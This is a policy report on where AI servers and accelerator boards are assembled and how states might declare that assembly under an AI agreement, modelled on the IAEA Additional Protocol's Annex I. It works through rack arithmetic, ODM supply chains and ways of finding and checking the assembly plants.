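# Declaring where AI servers and accelerator boards are assembled

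## How AI servers are built, and what declaring their assembly would mean

An AI server is a computer built around accelerators, the chip packages that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. Companies like these design the accelerators, but other firms manufacture them, and still others mount them on circuit boards, fit the boards into servers and load the servers into racks. A few contract manufacturers, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, do most of that assembly.

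In an assembly declaration, a state would report each plant in its territory that assembles AI servers or accelerator boards, and how many boards, trays or racks each plant produces. No such declaration exists today, and no treaty or law requires one. The idea borrows from nuclear safeguards, where Annex I of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Model Additional Protocol lists kinds of nuclear manufacturing that states must report. Whether a similar approach could work for AI depends first on how the hardware is assembled.

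### From silicon wafer to data centre

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a convenient example because it is in full production and Nvidia has published much of its design. It is a rack the size of a large refrigerator, and its 72 accelerators work as one machine.

Each of those accelerators, a Rubin GPU, begins as a pattern on a silicon wafer. A chip plant, owned in the case of Nvidia's GPUs by the Taiwanese company TSMC, builds up the circuits layer by layer. The finished wafer is then cut into separate rectangles of silicon called dies. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin* that a Rubin GPU has two main dies, each about as large as a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure.

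Next, a packaging plant sets the two dies beside eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), wires everything together on a common base and covers it with a metal lid that spreads the heat. HBM is made of memory chips stacked so that data reaches the processor quickly, and it comes from separate suppliers, mainly SK Hynix and Samsung. The package that leaves the plant is the accelerator, which can't run anything yet because it has no power supply, cooling or connection to other chips.

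Server makers number the levels of their work from 1 to 12. AMAX, an American server builder, uses Level 1 for single parts, and Level 12 is a cluster of several racks. Three of these levels matter most for counting accelerators.

Board assembly, or L6, puts the accelerator on a circuit board. Machines lay solder on the bare board and set the components in place, and an oven melts the solder to fix them. Nvidia's Strata board carries two Rubin GPUs, one Vera CPU (the general-purpose processor that feeds them data) and eight sockets for ordinary memory. Nvidia also markets the finished board as a "superchip". The name is a little misleading, because the product is three large processors on one motherboard, as Aubrey describes in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*. In the previous generation, Blackwell, workers fitted the metal plates that carry coolant over the chips at a later stage. Chu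 and colleagues report that with Rubin, the plates go on at L6, straight after soldering, so the board leaves the plant closer to finished than before.

Tray assembly, or L10, turns boards into a working server. A Rubin compute tray is a flat metal chassis with two Strata boards at the back and, at the front, four networking modules plus modules for power, management and data traffic. A vertical circuit board across the middle connects the two halves. Older trays needed many fragile internal cables, which slowed the work. The Rubin tray has none, and its modules slide into connectors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said assembly time had fallen from two hours a tray to five minutes. That is a vendor's figure for an automated line, but it is consistent with Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, which describes Nvidia staff putting a tray together in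 minutes during a laboratory visit. Testing takes longer than assembly. According to Gigabyte's *Server Manufacturing Levels*, a manufacturer at this level typically starts the server up, checks its firmware and components, and runs the processors hard to find the ones that fail early.

In rack integration, or L11, workers install 18 compute trays in a tall frame, along with nine switch trays that carry data between the GPUs, four power shelves and the pipework for liquid cooling. About five thousand copper cables at the back of the rack link the compute trays to the switches. The plant then tests the rack as a single system, which requires a large supply of electricity and coolant because one NVL72 can draw up to 220 kilowatts.

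From there the rack travels to a data centre, where technicians connect it to power, water and other racks. The division of work between factory and data centre is becoming less clear, though. In December 2026 Nvidia announced a plan with Foxconn to ship seven Vera Rubin racks in one container, with servers and cooling already assembled. Nvidia expects this to cut installation on a prepared site from about six months to as little as 14 days. If all seven were NVL72 racks, one container would hold 504 accelerators.

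### The arithmetic of a rack

The make-up of the NVL72 is regular enough to count by multiplication:

2 GPUs per board × 2 boards per tray × 18 trays per rack = 72 GPUs per rack

The published specifications support this. Nvidia's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 18 BlueField-4 data processors. The reference design has one CPU on each board and one BlueField-4 in each tray, so these figures imply 36 boards in 18 trays. AMAX's *LiquidMax® RackScale 72* (2025) also gives 18 compute trays, with four GPUs each, for the earlier Blackwell-generation rack.

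Because the ratios are fixed, a figure for one stage can be used to calculate figures for the others. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia said it was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, converted this into 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 stacks of memory. The numbers of boards and trays can be calculated the same way.

| Unit | In one NVL72 rack | In 1,000 NVL72 racks |
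|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 576 | 576,000 |
| Main GPU dies | 144 | 144,000 |
| Accelerators (GPU packages) | 72 | 72,000 |
| Boards (L6) | 36 | 36,000 |
| Compute trays (L10) | 18 | 18,000 |

The conversion assumes that every rack is an NVL72, so it may overstate the number of accelerators. Nvidia sells five kinds of rack under the Vera Rubin name, including ones built around CPUs, storage or network switches. A report that gave only a number of "Vera Rubin racks" would not show how many accelerators they contained.

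Even the word "GPU" has been ambiguous. In 2025 Nvidia called this same product the NVL144, because Huang was then counting each die as a GPU, and each package has two dies. In late December the company went back to counting packages and to the name NVL72. Two officials reporting the same rack in good faith that year could have given GPU counts that differed by a factor of two.

Not every board carries two accelerators. Nvidia's datasheet for the Vera Rubin family also lists an eight-GPU system, the HGX Rubin NVL8, for customers who want conventional servers rather than a whole rack, and a four-GPU system for scientific computing. Converting a count of boards into a count of accelerators therefore requires knowing each board's model.

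The level numbers are also ambiguous. Gigabyte warns that their scope varies with the manufacturer and the product. Its own L6 is a "barebones" server, which has a motherboard installed in a chassis with power and cooling, but possibly no GPU. Chu and colleagues use L6 for work on the board alone. That narrower sense is more useful for Rubin, since accelerators first join a larger product during board assembly. A form would have to describe the work itself, because if two plants reported only their "L6 output", one might be counting boards fitted with accelerators and the other barebones servers without any.

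### Whose server is it?

The name on a server is a poor guide to where it came from, because at least three kinds of company are involved in making it.

Chip designers such as Nvidia design accelerators and hire other companies to manufacture them. Original design manufacturers (ODMs), such as Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn, design and build servers that other companies sell or use under their own names. Foxconn does the same kind of work. Branded server makers, such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo, sell servers under their own names, regardless of who assembled them. Large cloud companies often buy directly from ODMs instead.

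With Rubin, original design manufacturers do less of the design. Nvidia now fixes the layout of the tray, and customers can change only the power, management and data-traffic modules, which must still fit Nvidia's slots. As a result, rival sellers' products are now very similar inside. HPE's *AI Rack-scale*, for instance, lists an "NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 by HPE". The label includes the names of the chip designer and the seller, but no assembler is mentioned.

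Manufacturers routinely assemble hardware for other firms. According to Chu and colleagues, only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron can build Rubin compute trays on automated lines. Smaller ODMs and branded makers either have one of those three make their trays or assemble them in-house without automation. In the Blackwell generation, many tray makers bought finished boards from Nvidia, which had paid someone else to assemble them. A board could therefore leave an ODM's plant as Nvidia's property, become a second manufacturer's property on arrival, and reach the data centre under a third company's name. Invoices would show the sequence of sales, but not necessarily which plant soldered the board.

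Supplier lists don't reliably show where AI servers are assembled. When Nvidia (2026) announced that Vera Rubin was ramping up, it named 29 companies as being in full-scale production. The list includes Dell and HPE alongside Foxconn and Wistron, but also MinIO and WEKA, which sell storage software, so being on it doesn't mean that a company runs an assembly plant.

The stages may also take place in different countries. Wiwynn's *Supply Chain Topology*, its map of its own operations, puts board and chassis work in Tainan, Taiwan, and Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Tray and rack work takes place in Johor Bahru too, and in Mexico and Czechia, which are closer to the customers. One accelerator could appear in Taiwan's figures as part of a board and in Mexico's as part of a rack, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

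### Why count, and what a declaration is

Governments might want to count AI hardware for much the same reason they have counted one another's missiles. If two states agree to limit how they develop or deploy powerful AI, each has reason to fear that the other will secretly break the agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may be unwilling to accept such limits without a way to check compliance. They divide this checking into confirming that the declared uses of large numbers of AI chips follow the rules and confirming that there are no large undeclared uses, including in hidden data centres. Production figures would help mainly with detecting hidden data centres, because inspectors who know roughly how many accelerators the world's plants have built can compare that total with the number they can locate. The total won't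 show how the accelerators are used, and much of the technology that might show this is unbuilt or untested.

In this setting, a declaration is a state's report about itself. On its own it is weak evidence, because a state can leave out what it wants to hide. It becomes useful when others can test it by visiting the plants, looking at trade records or comparing it with other states' declarations. It also commits the government to a number that can be shown to be wrong.

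### Four questions for judging a control point

A control point is a production stage that most of the goods must pass through, that takes place at few sites, and that is hard to copy or bypass. Asking states to declare a stage makes most sense if the stage roughly fits that description and if someone can enforce the reporting and check the reports. Four questions test whether a stage meets these conditions, and the same stage can do well on one and badly on another.

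How concentrated AI server assembly is depends heavily on what one counts. Nvidia says more than 350 factories in 30 countries are working on Vera Rubin, but that figure includes suppliers of all sorts. Only three companies have automated lines for its compute trays. An inspector needs to know how many plants put accelerators onto boards, into trays or into racks, and counting companies isn't enough because a company with six such plants has six places to visit.

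A few firms may dominate a stage of production because nobody else can do the work, or because they do it faster and more cheaply. The second reason seems to apply to the Rubin tray. Its cable-free design lets an automated line finish a tray in five minutes, but also makes assembly by hand easier than it was with Blackwell. A firm shut out of the big plants could probably still build trays, only more slowly. If a rule gave people a reason to avoid the dominant firms, assembly might not stay as concentrated.

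A declaration requirement can be enforced only if some government has the legal power to make the assembly plant report and to punish it if it doesn't. The plant, its parent company, the chip designer and the buyer may each be in a different country. Each country's government can obtain a different part of the record, and possibly none can obtain all of it.

To detect a false report, someone needs a second number that the reporting plant doesn't control, and the fixed ratios of the NVL72 help with the comparison. In a hypothetical case, a state declares that its plants assembled 10,000 Strata boards in a quarter, while packaging companies abroad recorded shipping 24,000 Rubin GPUs to those plants in the same quarter. At two GPUs per board, the declared boards account for 20,000 of them. The other 4,000 might be in stock waiting for boards, might have failed a test and been sent back, or might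 have supplied an undeclared assembly line.

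## How the Additional Protocol makes states declare nuclear manufacturing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep that promise. Under its basic agreement with the agency, each of these states reports its nuclear material, chiefly uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check the reports. The basic agreement mostly doesn't cover factories that make nuclear equipment. A new centrifuge contains no uranium, so a state could build hundreds without having to report them.

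After Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA's member states spent several years looking for remedies. One result was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the agency's Board of Governors approved in May 1997. Joining is voluntary, but states without nuclear weapons that join must accept the whole protocol, while nuclear-weapon states may choose which parts to accept.

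### Fifteen activities

The rule about manufacturing, Article 2.a.(iv) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), requires a state to give a "description of the scale of operations for each location" that carries out any of the 15 activities in Annex I.

| Item | Activity | What the product is for |
|---|---|---|
| i | Making centrifuge rotor tubes or assembling gas centrifuges | Enriching uranium by spinning it as a gas |
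| ii | Making diffusion barriers | Enriching uranium with porous filters |
| iii | Making or assembling laser-based systems | Enriching uranium with lasers |
| iv | Making or assembling electromagnetic isotope separators | Enriching uranium with magnets |
| v | Making or assembling columns or extraction equipment | Enriching uranium by chemical or ion exchange |
| vi | Making aerodynamic separation nozzles or vortex tubes | Enriching uranium by forcing gas around tight curves |
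| vii | Making or assembling uranium plasma generation systems | Enriching uranium in a plasma |
| viii | Making zirconium tubes | Encasing reactor fuel |
| ix | Making or upgrading heavy water or deuterium | Slowing neutrons in some reactors |
| x | Making nuclear grade graphite | Slowing neutrons in other reactors |
| xi | Making flasks for irradiated fuel | Moving and storing used fuel |
| xii | Making reactor control rods | Regulating the chain reaction |
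| xiii | Making criticality safe tanks and vessels | Holding dissolved fuel without starting a chain reaction |
| xiv | Making irradiated fuel element chopping machines | Cutting used fuel open so that acid can dissolve it |
| xv | Building hot cells | Handling highly radioactive material by remote control |

Each of the 15 activities has a technical definition. Eleven of the definitions come from Annex II, a much longer list of equipment and materials that states must report when they export them. The other four are in Annex I itself.

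Centrifuge rotor tubes show how specific these definitions can be. A rotor tube is the thin-walled cylinder that spins inside a gas centrifuge, with its wall moving at 300 metres a second or more. To meet the definition, a tube must have a wall no thicker than 12 millimetres, a diameter between 75 and 400 millimetres, and be made of a strong, light material, such as an aluminium alloy above a stated tensile strength. The phrase "especially designed or prepared" in the definition leaves some room to argue about a tube's purpose, but an official could settle much of the question by measuring the tube and checking its materials certificate.

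Item i leaves out the parts of a centrifuge that don't rotate, which according to Annex II are not difficult to make and need no unusual materials. It therefore covers a component that is hard to make and the assembly of components into a working machine. For AI hardware, the closest equivalents would be the accelerator package and the assembly of boards or trays.

Annex I defines nuclear grade graphite only by its properties. The graphite's impurities must absorb fewer neutrons than five parts per million of boron would, and its density must exceed 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre. Annex II uses the same two figures but adds that the graphite must be for use in a reactor, and it sets a threshold of 30 tonnes a year for each recipient country.

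Governments disagreed about whether states should have to declare graphite and heavy water only when they were made for reactors. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, trace the dispute through the records of Committee 24, the group of member states that negotiated the text. The committee left out the words "for nuclear reactor use", and Australia, the United States and Britain took the omission to mean that states would report both materials whatever they were made for. Germany replied that vagueness about details sometimes helps produce consensus.

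The same accelerator can train a language model or forecast the weather, so if a definition depended on intended use, a manufacturer could take its product off the list by naming a different use. A definition based on measurable properties is harder to dispute.

Hot cells are the only item that states report as a construction project. A hot cell is a shielded chamber in which operators handle radioactive material with remote equipment. A cell counts if it, or the group of connected cells it belongs to, has a volume of at least six cubic metres and shielding equivalent to at least half a metre of dense concrete.

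### What goes into an entry

The Protocol doesn't include a form for this information, but states can use the one in the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004). The guidelines aren't binding, but by 2004 almost every state that had submitted a declaration had followed the agency's format.

A state makes a separate entry for each place and each activity. The entry must give the workshop's own address, even if it also gives the parent company's name and address, and the workshop's address must be exact enough for the IAEA to find the place on a detailed map. If the address is ambiguous, the state must add coordinates. The state then describes the products and indicates the scale of production, giving either the approximate capacity and how much of it the plant used, or the output.

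The guidelines include sample entries for an imaginary country, Ruritania. The entry for a company called Rotating Machines Inc. contains roughly this information:

| Part of the form | Ruritania's entry |
|---|---|
| Cross-reference | Declaration 3, entry 21 |
| Annex I item | i |
| Location | Rotating Machines Inc., 17 Cook St., Palo Bajo, in building RA-18 of a nuclear research site |
| Scale of operations | Makes rotor tubes and assembles centrifuges for a pilot enrichment plant. Capacity is about 200 tubes and centrifuges a year, and the company made 20 in the period. Some areas will need managed access. |

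The cross-reference leads to a description of the building, where another organisation rents about a third of the space. The entry has no serial numbers and no breakdown by month. The meaning of "the period" is also unclear, since the declaration is dated "as of" a single day. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) suggests giving production over the previous twelve months.

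A state's first declaration is due within 180 days of its Additional Protocol entering into force. After that, the state sends an update by 15 May each year covering the previous calendar year. If an update doesn't mention an earlier entry, the IAEA assumes the entry still holds. When a plant stops making a listed item, the state sends a final declaration and doesn't have to report that production again unless it restarts.

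Even rough entries can show a trend. In the first Ruritanian declaration, a heavy water plant has a capacity of about 200 tonnes a year and uses half of it. In the next, capacity has grown to 300 tonnes and the plant uses about 70%. Annual output has therefore risen from about 100 tonnes to about 210. According to the second entry, this is because the company is also building up a stock for export.

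This calendar would be slow for AI hardware. If a plant opened on 1 January 2027, the state could wait until 15 May 2028 to report it. At an illustrative rate of 100 NVL72 racks a month, the plant would have assembled 1,600 racks containing 115,200 accelerators by the end of April 2028, before the report was due.

### What states may leave out

The IAEA's guidelines also list what a state need not declare. These exemptions are fairly sensible for nuclear equipment, but some would cause problems in an industry whose designers, assemblers and customers are in different countries.

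States don't have to report a general ability to make listed items if nobody is making them. Rotating Machines reports a capacity of 200 because it made 20 centrifuges. If it had made none, it would have no entry. Similarly, a factory that solders ordinary server boards might be able to switch to accelerator boards, but a declaration on the IAEA's model wouldn't mention the factory until it had switched. The buyer's government might know about the order months earlier but would have no duty to report it.

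A state also doesn't report manufacturing done on its behalf in another state. The IAEA reasons that the other state will generally report the items when it exports them. Under a similar rule for AI servers, the American government presumably wouldn't declare boards that a contractor in Taiwan assembled for Nvidia, and neither would the country where the customer planned to install them. Only Taiwan's authorities would report the boards, and if they hadn't joined the agreement, no one would report either the production or the export.

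The Protocol is broader on research than on manufacturing. Under Article 2.a.(i), a state must declare certain nuclear research "carried out anywhere" if the state funds, authorises or controls it. An AI agreement could likewise make a chip designer's home state report the foreign plants that the designer hires. Two states would then report the same boards, so their reports could be checked against each other, but adding them together would count those boards twice.

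A third omission concerns components. Companies that make the thick windows or remote manipulators for hot cells don't appear in the declaration, although the builder of the hot cell does. An AI declaration could reasonably leave out makers of cables, metal chassis and cooling plates. But an accelerator board is itself a component of a rack, so if the listed activity were rack integration, a country that assembled boards and exported all of them might have nothing to declare.

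The negotiating record contains another exemption. Several items cover "manufacture or assembly", and Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that a state has to report only one of the two and can choose differently for each place. An AI entry covering "board, tray or rack assembly" would have the same weakness. Wiwynn's site in Johor Bahru does all three, so Malaysia could report only racks while another country reported only boards. Nobody could then add up the figures or trace boards from one country to the next. A drafter could avoid this by replacing "or" with "and" and requiring a separate number for each stage.

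### What the IAEA compares the figures with

States keep detailed accounts of their nuclear material. Operators periodically count and measure it, compare the result with their records and investigate significant differences. The rules for Annex I declarations are much looser. The IAEA uses these declarations to judge whether a country's manufacturing is consistent with the rest of its nuclear programme. It is not allowed to check them systematically, but its inspectors can ask to visit a plant if they find an inconsistency.

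The IAEA compares the scale of manufacturing with the state's own needs and its declared exports. States report exports of Annex II equipment every quarter, including the quantity and where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm a delivery. States also submit their approved plans for nuclear development over the next ten years.

Suppose that Ruritania's pilot plant needs about 20 new centrifuges a year and that Ruritania exports none. An output of 20 would match that need. If Rotating Machines made 200, the IAEA would want to know what happened to the other 180.

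This purpose helps explain the vague phrase "scale of operations". Earlier drafts called for each plant's annual production and approximate capacity. Brazil objected that these figures were sensitive, and Belgium thought companies would be reluctant to release production figures. The United States wanted enough information to notice a large gap between capacity and output, while Germany thought order-of-magnitude estimates would be enough. The chairman then proposed the current wording. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the committee never discussed what the phrase meant, and agreed only that the data need not be precise.

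An order-of-magnitude estimate would be of little use for AI hardware. Vera Rubin output is estimated at 72,000 GPUs a month in December 2026. At that rate, an error of just 10% would be 7,200 GPUs, or 100 full racks. An order-of-magnitude estimate could leave far more unaccounted for.

A more basic problem is that AI has nothing equivalent to a declared nuclear programme. The IAEA can interpret a count of centrifuges because the state has already told it about its nuclear facilities, material and plans. No treaty makes states list their data centres or report how many accelerators are in them, so an inspector who learned that Mexico had assembled 5,000 racks could not tell whether that was too many.

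A register of data centres would probably fill this gap best. States would list every site above a certain size and the number of accelerators installed there, and inspectors could compare the total with production. The register would also need to include stored and scrapped accelerators, or the two totals would not match.

A treaty limit on production could also provide a standard. If states agreed to build no more than a certain number of accelerators a year, inspectors could compare output directly with that limit, though they still wouldn't know where the accelerators had gone. Companies' construction plans seem less suitable as a standard because companies change them often and have commercial reasons to exaggerate or conceal them.

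Even with a register, inspectors couldn't simply copy the IAEA's method of looking at one state at a time. Ruritania makes its centrifuges for its own enrichment plant, but a country that assembles AI servers may export nearly all of them, so inspectors could learn little from its own data centres about whether its output was reasonable. They would have to compare the assemblers' exports with the registers of the importing countries. A large importer outside the agreement would make this comparison much weaker, since any missing accelerators might have gone there.

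Discrepancies would also be harder to interpret. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use, so a secret enrichment plant is a clear violation. Accelerators missing from a register might be in a hidden data centre or in a university laboratory too small to have to register.

### Why the list is short

The IAEA's staff proposed 16 items, and the final list has 15. The negotiators removed beryllium, boron-10, enriched lithium and tritium, and added criticality safe tanks, chopping machines and hot cells.

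The deleted materials all have some connection with nuclear weapons or reactors, but most also have other uses. Beryllium, for example, can reflect neutrons back into a reactor, but so can water. The staff wanted to include beryllium, boron-10 and tritium as signs of activities that produce nuclear material. Canada proposed a list without them, limited to items directly related to running reactors, enriching uranium, making fuel and reprocessing it. Germany opposed a broader approach to enrichment equipment, arguing that governments couldn't be expected to recognise every non-nuclear technology that someone might adapt.

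Tritium caused the sharpest disagreement. Australia and others pointed out that it is essential to thermonuclear weapons and makes simpler fission weapons more powerful. Japan had argued earlier that a state needs an atomic bomb before it can build a hydrogen bomb, so safeguards that prevented the first would make reports on tritium unnecessary. There wasn't enough support to include tritium, and the chairman encouraged states to report such materials voluntarily. The IAEA's sample entries include one such voluntary report, on the beryllium and bismuth output of a company in the fictional state of Ruritania.

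The committee also removed maintenance from the list. The staff had argued that a country using sensitive equipment has to maintain it, even if it bought the equipment abroad. The committee decided that maintenance would rarely take place in a state that had no other reason to report the site. That assumption may not hold for AI servers, because an independent repair shop could fix faulty accelerator boards without assembling new ones.

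Richard Hooper, then a senior IAEA official, suggested that the committee approach these choices by distinguishing items that are necessary and sufficient signs of a process producing nuclear material from items that merely suggest one. Accelerator boards don't fit neatly into either group, because today's large AI data centres need them, but a shipment of boards doesn't show that anyone is training a dangerous model or breaking an agreement.

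### Gaps in the annexes

Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, describes the Annex I activities as chokepoints in the production of weapons-usable material and identifies several technologies that the annex misses. One is a reactor that gets neutrons from a particle accelerator (unrelated to AI accelerators). A 2013 report for Sweden's nuclear regulator estimated that such a machine could produce three to four kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. The machine need not be on a declared nuclear site, so inspectors might not know where to look.

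Mayhew also recommends adding plants that specialise in extracting tritium and factories that make breeding blankets, the lithium-containing layers in fusion reactors that produce tritium when neutrons strike them. A planned demonstration fusion plant would need about 300 grams of tritium a day, so tritium, which negotiators left out in 1997, could become much more common.

Storage is another possible gap. Inspectors can visit a warehouse on a nuclear site, but Mayhew notes that the Protocol wouldn't necessarily cover a warehouse elsewhere, even if it held listed equipment. An AI agreement would often face this problem, because boards can sit in a warehouse after one plant solders them and before another puts them into trays. A declaration that covered only assembly plants would miss those boards.

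Some of the definitions are outdated. Annex II's entry for reactor pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997, and it doesn't mention the circulators that do the same job in gas-cooled reactors. Definitions of AI hardware based on product names would probably become outdated faster, as Nvidia's switch from "NVL144" back to "NVL72" suggests.

The annexes are supposed to be fairly easy to update. Under Article 16.b, the Board of Governors can amend them on the advice of a working group of experts that any member state may join. Changes take effect four months after the Board adopts them. During the negotiations, some governments wanted each state to approve amendments for itself. The committee rejected this, and Germany warned that it would be cumbersome and leave states with different lists.

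When Mayhew's study appeared in March 2022, nobody had used this procedure, and the annexes hadn't changed in 25 years. A committee on safeguards created in 2005 considered an update, but it met six times over two years without agreeing on a single recommendation. Mayhew reports that many people saw the committee as more a political exercise than a technical one. This suggests that a simple amendment procedure helps little when governments disagree about the system as a whole.

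## Finding the assemblers: firms, plants and countries

A government can't declare plants it doesn't know about. Nuclear authorities already have this problem, because a private company that makes parts for a nuclear facility may not realise it has anything to report. *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol* (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, 2017) describes a five-step method for searching for such companies using public information, such as company websites, news articles and scientific papers. The US Department of Energy teaches this method to other governments. The applications to AI servers below are illustrations.

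### Searching in five steps

The authority begins by listing organisations that might do declarable work. A nuclear authority looks beyond known users of nuclear material to universities, hospitals and private firms. For AI servers, the list would start with the original design manufacturers (ODMs) and branded server makers, then add electronics factories that might have switched products. Ciudad Juárez, on Mexico's border with Texas, has several candidates. According to the Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, Acer opened a plant there in 1998, and Foxconn, Asus, Tatung and Wistron followed, making personal computers for brands such as Hewlett-Packard. In 2026 Inventec, another Taiwanese ODM, announced a US$450 million investment in the city, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* (2026).

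The second step is to choose sources, and stock-exchange filings are a good one because they give the legal names of subsidiaries. For example, Focus Taiwan's *Foxconn injects new funds into U.S. unit, said to be AI-server related* (2026) reports that Foxconn told the Taiwan Stock Exchange it had put another US$295 million into a subsidiary called Foxconn Assembly LLC. An industry source said the money was for AI servers. A searcher would still need to find the plant's address and learn what the plant does.

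Job advertisements might help show which kind of assembly a plant does. A vacancy for technicians to test liquid-cooled racks would suggest rack integration, while one for engineers to run soldering lines would suggest board assembly. The number of vacancies is a poor guide to output, though. Foxconn says in its results for the second quarter of 2026, published by I-Connect007 (2026), that machines do almost all of its work in mounting components on boards.

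Third, the authority writes search queries, which for servers would have to cover several names and languages. Foxconn's legal name is Hon Hai Precision Industry, which Taiwanese newspapers write as 鴻海 and mainland Chinese ones as 鸿海, so a search for "Foxconn" alone would miss much of the record.

The fourth step is to decide who searches, how often, and how they judge what they find. Kovacic and colleagues suggest that an authority might check general news weekly and scientific publications yearly. Judging credibility can be harder than finding the information. In November 2025, Lee's *Foxconn can make 1,000 AI racks a week* (2025) put the whole company's capacity at 1,000 racks a week. Four months later, Focus Taiwan's *Foxconn expects Q1 AI server rack shipments to grow at rapid pace* (2026) put the 2026 capacity of Foxconn's American production hub alone at 2,000 racks a week.

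Both figures could be correct if the American plants were growing very fast. But the 2,000 may have been a target for the whole company, since Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, also said that its rack shipments could double in 2026. If every rack were an NVL72, 2,000 racks a week would contain 144,000 accelerators, twice Nvidia's reported Vera Rubin shipments for all of December 2026. Foxconn also builds older racks and racks for other chip designers, so these two numbers are compatible, but an inspector should ask the company before recording 2,000 a week as the output of one American site.

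Last, the authority needs a procedure for contacting the firms it finds, explaining the rules and recording the result. Kovacic and colleagues recommend recording negative results too, with reasons, so that staff don't repeat the work a year later and can explain why a plant is missing from the declaration. The US government developed a program with a series of yes-or-no questions to help someone who knows the workshop but not the treaty tell whether an activity is likely to count. A version for AI hardware might include questions about whether anyone at the address solders accelerators onto boards, fits such boards into trays, or installs those trays in racks.

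Other governments could run the same search from abroad and compare the result with the state's declaration. The search works best for firms that don't know they should report, since they have no reason to hide their announcements.

### Which firms do which stage

More firms are involved at each later stage of assembling Nvidia's hardware. Chu and colleagues name Wistron and Foxconn as the main suppliers of accelerator boards for both Blackwell and Rubin. Quanta and smaller firms without automated lines join them in assembling trays. A wide range of ODMs and branded makers then install the trays in racks.

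This account dates from February 2026, before Foxconn's Rubin racks entered mass production in the third quarter, but later reports broadly agree with it. The April issue of *Server Market Bulletin* (2026), from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, names Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta as the ODMs gaining from cloud companies' demand. In November, ASUS showed a Rubin NVL72 rack under its own name in Chicago and said it would increase shipments that quarter, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026). That is consistent with many companies selling racks, although ASUS's trays might come from one of the three automated producers.

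These reports don't show whether Wistron and Foxconn still make most of the boards. Nvidia presumably knows, and market researchers may have good estimates. The March issue of TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) has a section on how fast each ODM's L6 motherboard production grew in 2025. A government could buy such data, though it would need to ask how many of the motherboards had accelerators on them.

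Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and the leading assemblers of servers with these chips are partly different from those of Nvidia racks. According to the same March bulletin, Foxconn leads in Nvidia racks, while Inventec and Wiwynn concentrate on servers with custom chips. TrendForce reported in November 2025 that Foxconn also works directly with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so the division isn't strict. Chu and colleagues write that AMD sells the accelerators and boards for its Helios rack, while ODMs buy part of the memory and assemble the rack. AMD's records could therefore help count boards, but the ODMs would know more about finished racks.

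The search for assemblers should include servers with custom chips. Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, reports that servers for Google and Amazon supported Taiwanese suppliers' revenue while the suppliers waited for Rubin production to grow. The market research company IDC tracks servers with accelerators other than GPUs, a category that includes custom chips. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*, put revenue from these servers at $27.5 billion, more than three times the figure a year earlier. Revenue from GPU servers was $87.4 billion. The non-GPU share of accelerated-server revenue rose from about 11% to 24% in a year, and a list based only on Nvidia's partners could miss much of that share.

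### Why market shares mislead

Foxconn puts its share of the world's AI server market at just over 40%, according to Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai's 2026 capex to focus on AI expansion* (2026). 快科技's *鸿海：未来18个月AI服务器产能已被订满* (2026) reports Liu's target of about 45% for 2027 and 50% in later years. Neither report defines an AI server or explains whether the share is of revenue, servers or accelerators.

A firm's market share can depend heavily on the unit counted. Suppose one firm ships 10 NVL72 racks and another ships 90 servers with eight accelerators each. Both have shipped 720 accelerators, so each has half the market by that measure. If every rack counts as one server, the first firm's share is 10%. If each of its 180 compute trays counts as a server, its share is 67%.

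IDC defines its server categories, but its "ODM Direct" category shows how servers are sold, not where they are assembled. It covers servers that ODMs sell straight to users, mostly large cloud companies. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports that the category's share of server revenue fell from 64.1% to 50.2% in a year. The table below takes the later quarters of 2025 from Seminara and Fernandez (2025, 2026) and the second quarter of both years from Stolarski and colleagues.

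| Quarter | ODM Direct share of server revenue | ODM Direct revenue, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 64.1% | 60.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 60.6% | 66.3 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 59.4% | 66.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.2% | 66.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 50.2% | 61.5 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53.9% | 89.7 |

IDC counts server revenue by vendor, so if an ODM assembles a server for Dell, the sale appears under Dell. ODM Direct's share fell because branded makers sold more, which is little evidence that contract manufacturers lost assembly work to them. Dell's server revenue rose by 165% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and ODMs may well have assembled many of those servers. ODM Direct revenue also grew over the same year, by 35%.

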